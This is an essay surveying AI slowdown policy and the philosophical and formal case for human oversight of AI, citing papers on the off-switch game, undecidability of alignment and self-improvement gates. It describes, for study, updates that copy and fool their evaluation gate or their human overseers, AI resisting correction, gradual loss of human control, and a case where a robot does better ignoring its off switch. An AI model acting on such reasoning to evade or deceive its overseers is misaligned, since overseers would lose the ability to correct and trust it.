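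The delays are short because the laboratory continues its research during a wait, using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the amount of research AI can do doubles every 180 days. A model that is 14 days out of date can then do 95% as much as the newest one. If the amount doubled every 20 days, the older model could do only 62% as much. A fixed wait therefore slows research more as progress gets faster, as a control rod should, but has little effect when progress is slower.

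Critics who want a much longer slowdown were unimpressed by Amodei's proposals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei hoped in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve this.

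Besides the delay, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, which a model of arrival dates can't capture.

### What governments have done

Outside checks on AI companies are voluntary so far under American policy. In September 2026, leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due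 until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

Britain has asked for a broader commitment. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Such an agreement could make it easier for companies to slow down together. It would still have to specify what control means when people can't follow the AI's work, since a person who approves whatever an AI recommends has only nominal control.

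### The case against slowing down

Some people think these measures are unnecessary because no explosion is coming. If François Chollet is right that bottlenecks will keep progress roughly steady, ordinary oversight has time to adapt, and a compulsory wait only postpones useful products. Others expect very capable AI soon but think it will change the world slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that differing views about the speed of this change explain much of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. She suggests asking how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. At two years of progress per calendar year, governments can respond to problems as they appear, but at fifty, most of their procedures are too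 slow.

AI could also speed up safety research and the work of government, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. But safety work would have to keep pace with AI's capabilities, and AI can't speed up some defences, such as vaccines, as much.

A slowdown would also cause some deaths if AI could bring cures forward by years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He supports a slowdown anyway because he thinks the risks have grown too serious, but he opposes stopping altogether.

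It may be possible to make an intelligence explosion safer without delaying it much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, and a remaining 51% chance of catastrophe would hardly show that slowing down further is unnecessary.

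Competition with China is the most common objection to slowing down. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of office work by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up much of that lead if China didn't slow down too. Lifland concludes that a long slowdown needs an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting its access to chips, and has room for reasonable precautions.

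The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and Parekh (2026) sides with him in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia gains from faster growth because it sells the chips all these companies need, and the leading laboratories might gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

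Governments could also misuse the power to slow AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking dangerous models, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He would still rather have a government make those judgements than leave companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

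## Is some human judgement needed whichever position is right?

Suppose a woman hires an architect to rebuild her house. She may overrule him because she knows that the cellar floods every spring and he doesn't. She may also overrule him because it is her house and she would rather have a bigger kitchen than a second bathroom. Once he knows about the flooding, she no longer has the first reason to overrule him, but she can still do so because the house is hers.

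There are two reasons for people to oversee an AI system. They may know something it doesn't, and they may have the authority to decide what it is for. If the argument from limits is right, both reasons remain. In an intelligence explosion, people would have less and less knowledge that the systems lacked, so the case for oversight would come to rest on authority.

### How human knowledge loses its value

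*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how the value of human knowledge shrinks. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 to her. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so her judgement adds almost nothing. But if she also decides wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot serves her better by ignoring the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give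 the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI who each see only part of the situation. An AI that knew everything would never need to defer to the person. Telling the person more can make the AI defer less, so having better-informed overseers isn't a complete solution.

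Both models define the robot's success as whatever benefits the person. They show when it helps to listen to her, but they assume that the robot should serve her.

### Can people see what machines can't?

Li and colleagues suggest that there are judgements no machine can make by following rules. They start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. These show that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it, including the statement that the axioms are consistent.

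In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when a mathematician adds that statement as a new axiom. The stronger system has its own consistency statement, which she can add in turn, and so on beyond any finite number of steps. Turing labelled the steps with ordinal notations, so he called the systems ordinal logics. With well-chosen labels, every true statement that all whole numbers have some checkable property becomes provable at some step. But no mechanical test can always tell valid labels from invalid ones. Turing called the ability to recognise a valid label "intuition" and the skill of working within the rules "ingenuity".

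Li and colleagues compare this with an AI monitor, which also follows rules and sometimes needs information from outside. The comparison doesn't show that people have the intuition that machines lack. In Turing's proof, the label that makes a statement provable is valid only if the statement is true, so a mathematician who could recognise that the label was valid would already have to know that the statement was true.

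Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether it will keep its goal for ever. For any program P, they construct a system that runs P in the background, one instruction at a time. The system pursues its authorised goal while P is running and permanently switches to another goal if P stops. It keeps its goal for ever only if P never stops, so an algorithm that could judge all these systems would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Several checking programs working together can't do it either, because together they amount to one larger program.

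*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from similar theorems, that no verifier can certify an AGI's safe behaviour over all possible inputs. But many particular programs are easy to judge even when no method works for all programs. For example, a program that prints the date and then stops will clearly stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They point out that developers could still build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. This gets around the theorem, but it is far from a practical method, because a proof would need an exact definition of alignment.

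People face the same limit. A human inspector would also have to work out whether P ever stops, which for some programs would mean settling a hard mathematical conjecture. Li and colleagues concede that it would take a separate argument to show that people can do what no algorithm can.

### Improvement without certificates

Majumdar argues that self-improvement can't rely on an AI certifying its own generality. His argument uses a similar result, Rice's theorem, which covers programs that may run for ever. But his agents have fixed budgets, so a checker with enough time could run each agent on a task until its budget ran out. If there were infinitely many tasks, the checker could estimate the agent's performance from a sample. Majumdar also accepts that an agent may improve on the tasks it has tried, and those tasks could include AI research.

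In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a more practical check, an automated gate such as a set of tests. No gate can accept every update that improves a system and reject all others. An update could contain a copy of the gate and run it to find the gate's verdict on the update. If the update then works well when the verdict is "reject" and badly when it is "accept", the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate random doesn't help, and keeping it secret only makes such an update harder to design.

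The trick fails if the gate counts only what an update achieves within a time limit. Running the gate takes longer than the limit, so an update that has to run it first can't finish in time. Under such a limit, a gate can reliably pick an improvement, as measured by its own tests, from a finite list of proposals.

Researchers already build systems that improve themselves in this way. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its code only after proving that the change will help, so it misses infinitely many real improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proofs with coding tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this system raised its score on a set of programming problems from 20% to 50%.

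*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise in which the user limits the chance that the system ever accepts an update that doesn't help. With a limit of 5%, the system might allow a 2.5% risk on the first update and 1.25% on the second, halving the risk each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The guarantee covers only the measure the user chose, and the system may find no improvements.

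A poor measure can do harm even if every test works perfectly. In a case like one Moser and colleagues construct, a system can do ten tasks, but too slowly for the tests' time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another, so it scores 1 but can do only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can do only five. Every update passed even though it made the system worse. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but a machine could run that test too.

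Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person. But a person wouldn't necessarily judge better, because an update that could predict her decisions could fool her with the same trick.

### Why a learned objective differs from the intended one

Training gives a better reason to keep correction possible. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained system never pursues exactly what its developer intended. They divide its shortfall, measured against the objective it was trained on, into three parts:

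shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose a bus company trains a program to write timetables that minimise the average wait. Approximation error occurs if even the best program of its size can't produce perfect timetables. Estimation error occurs because the program learned from last year's passengers, who differ from next year's. Optimisation error occurs if training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice none is exactly zero.

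The objective may also be wrong. The program could cut the average wait by dropping village stops that few people use, even though the company never wanted that. Maier and colleagues warn that such gaps between the objective and what people want get worse under strong optimisation, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They expect highly optimised systems to eventually work against their developers' intentions and resist correction, and they want a limit on how far companies optimise general-purpose AI.

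Some gap almost certainly exists, but it may be small. A timetable that makes passengers wait four seconds longer than necessary is imperfect but harmless. Predicting disaster requires further assumptions about how errors grow, and Maier and colleagues rely partly on the fact that nobody can show in advance where the danger begins. This uncertainty is weak evidence that disaster is likely, but a good reason to ensure that someone can still change a system's objective after training.

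Anthropic gives a similar reason in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it, because training may have failed to give Claude the intended values. The company admits that it may impose restrictions it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy, and it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. This reason for oversight would also weaken if people learned to check an AI's values.

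A more capable timetable program might detect the villagers' problem and flag it. But even with perfect information, someone would have to decide whether shorter waits in town are worth losing the village stops.

### Who decides what a system is for?

Li and colleagues base their main conclusion on this kind of decision. They argue that finding out what someone wants takes only information, but changing a system's goal takes authority. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) similarly notes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. The law already treats organisations as responsible for their systems. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

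In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide for them. He imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. By this argument, an AI's growing ability wouldn't reduce people's authority over what it is for.

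The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replies that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund also thinks competence matters. A coin toss gives everyone an equal chance, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because discussion and voting do better than chance, in a way acceptable to all reasonable points of view. An AI that governed better might still lack that acceptance.

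The legal philosopher Joseph Raz leaves more room for AI. In his theory, as *The Service Conception* explains, someone has authority over you on a matter if following their directives would lead you to act better, by reasons that already apply to you, and if getting the right answer matters more than deciding for yourself. An AI could easily meet both conditions for drug doses, but hardly for whom to marry. Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a requirement Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If Raz is right, people's authority shrinks as AI improves, but only over some questions and only where they can tell that the AI does better.

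### Can people delegate authority and take it back?

Li and colleagues conclude that people or institutions must keep the power to set and revise goals. This is partly true by definition, since they consider only systems that serve human purposes. It also requires less human judgement than it may seem to. If voters authorised an AI to revise its own goals, even revisions made decades later would trace back to that one vote. The important question is whether the voters could withdraw the authority.

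People already delegate decisions to institutions that know more than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because people can monitor the institution and take its powers away. Legislators can see whether a central bank meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. The Roman Senate could give a dictator sweeping powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus received them in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. However, Rost notes that emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

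Rost expects these checks to fail together if an AI is so capable that its overseers can't evaluate it. A secretive central bank can still answer to legislators who understand its results, but an AI far more capable than its overseers might even shape the measures they use to judge it. This conclusion follows partly from Rost's definition of an extreme gap in capability as one that leaves overseers unable to judge for themselves. Citizens might still be able to judge an AI that sets interest rates, since they can observe inflation and unemployment. Rost also considers only a single system and accepts that several AIs checking each other might do better.

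People can lose control of a decision even when they officially make it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI considers a thousand plans for a town and shows the mayor three, it has made most of the decision before she chooses.

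The law can make it easier to take authority back from an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which cancelling an agent's authority also cancels the credentials of every agent it has delegated work to. This would work even if the agent refused to cooperate, because banks and suppliers in the system would stop dealing with it. It would do little against an agent that could get what it needed from those outside the system.

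A legal right to take back control may be useless if nobody can do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how many individually reasonable delegations could together leave people permanently without influence. Suppose a town gives an AI its planning, then its budget, then its legal work, and each service improves. After thirty years the council could still vote to end the arrangement, but nobody would know how to run the town. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the related worry that consent to an AI's judgement stops being conditional if nobody feels qualified to challenge it.

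### Whose interests count, and what if people choose badly?

The person with authority over a system may not be the one it affects. An employer decides what a hiring program is for, but the program can harm applicants. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the employer's standard is legitimate. Anthropic warns that an AI that always obeyed would be only as good as the people controlling it, and wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions. But Anthropic wrote that rule itself, and Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls for a check on such documents.

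One option is to let the public decide how companies align their models. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) think the most promising argument for this is that an AI's alignment can coerce its users. Supporters would have to show that this coercion happens and is illegitimate, that a democratic process would justify it, and that leaving the decision to experts couldn't prevent the wrong.

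AI systems might have interests too. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude's interests matter morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that nothing in principle prevents an AI from judging and restraining its own actions by moral norms, an ability that some philosophers treat as part of being a person. If AI systems were persons, people would have to consider more than human interests when deciding what those systems were for. But Estlund's question would still apply, because being a person doesn't entitle anyone to rule over others.

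People with authority will sometimes choose badly. Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which bind others even when they are wrong. A jailer who frees a convicted man because he is sure the jury made a mistake acts wrongly, even if the man is innocent. Estlund accepts that this has limits. Within those limits, an AI that was sure voters had chosen the worse of two budgets should still carry out their choice, and the voters could choose again the next year.

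If voters gave up control for good, they couldn't later correct that decision. Some might still make it willingly if an AI governed well. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost applies to AI, gives a reason to refuse even then. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person treats them kindly. A benevolent AI that nobody could overrule would still dominate the people it served, and later generations would live under it without having agreed to it.
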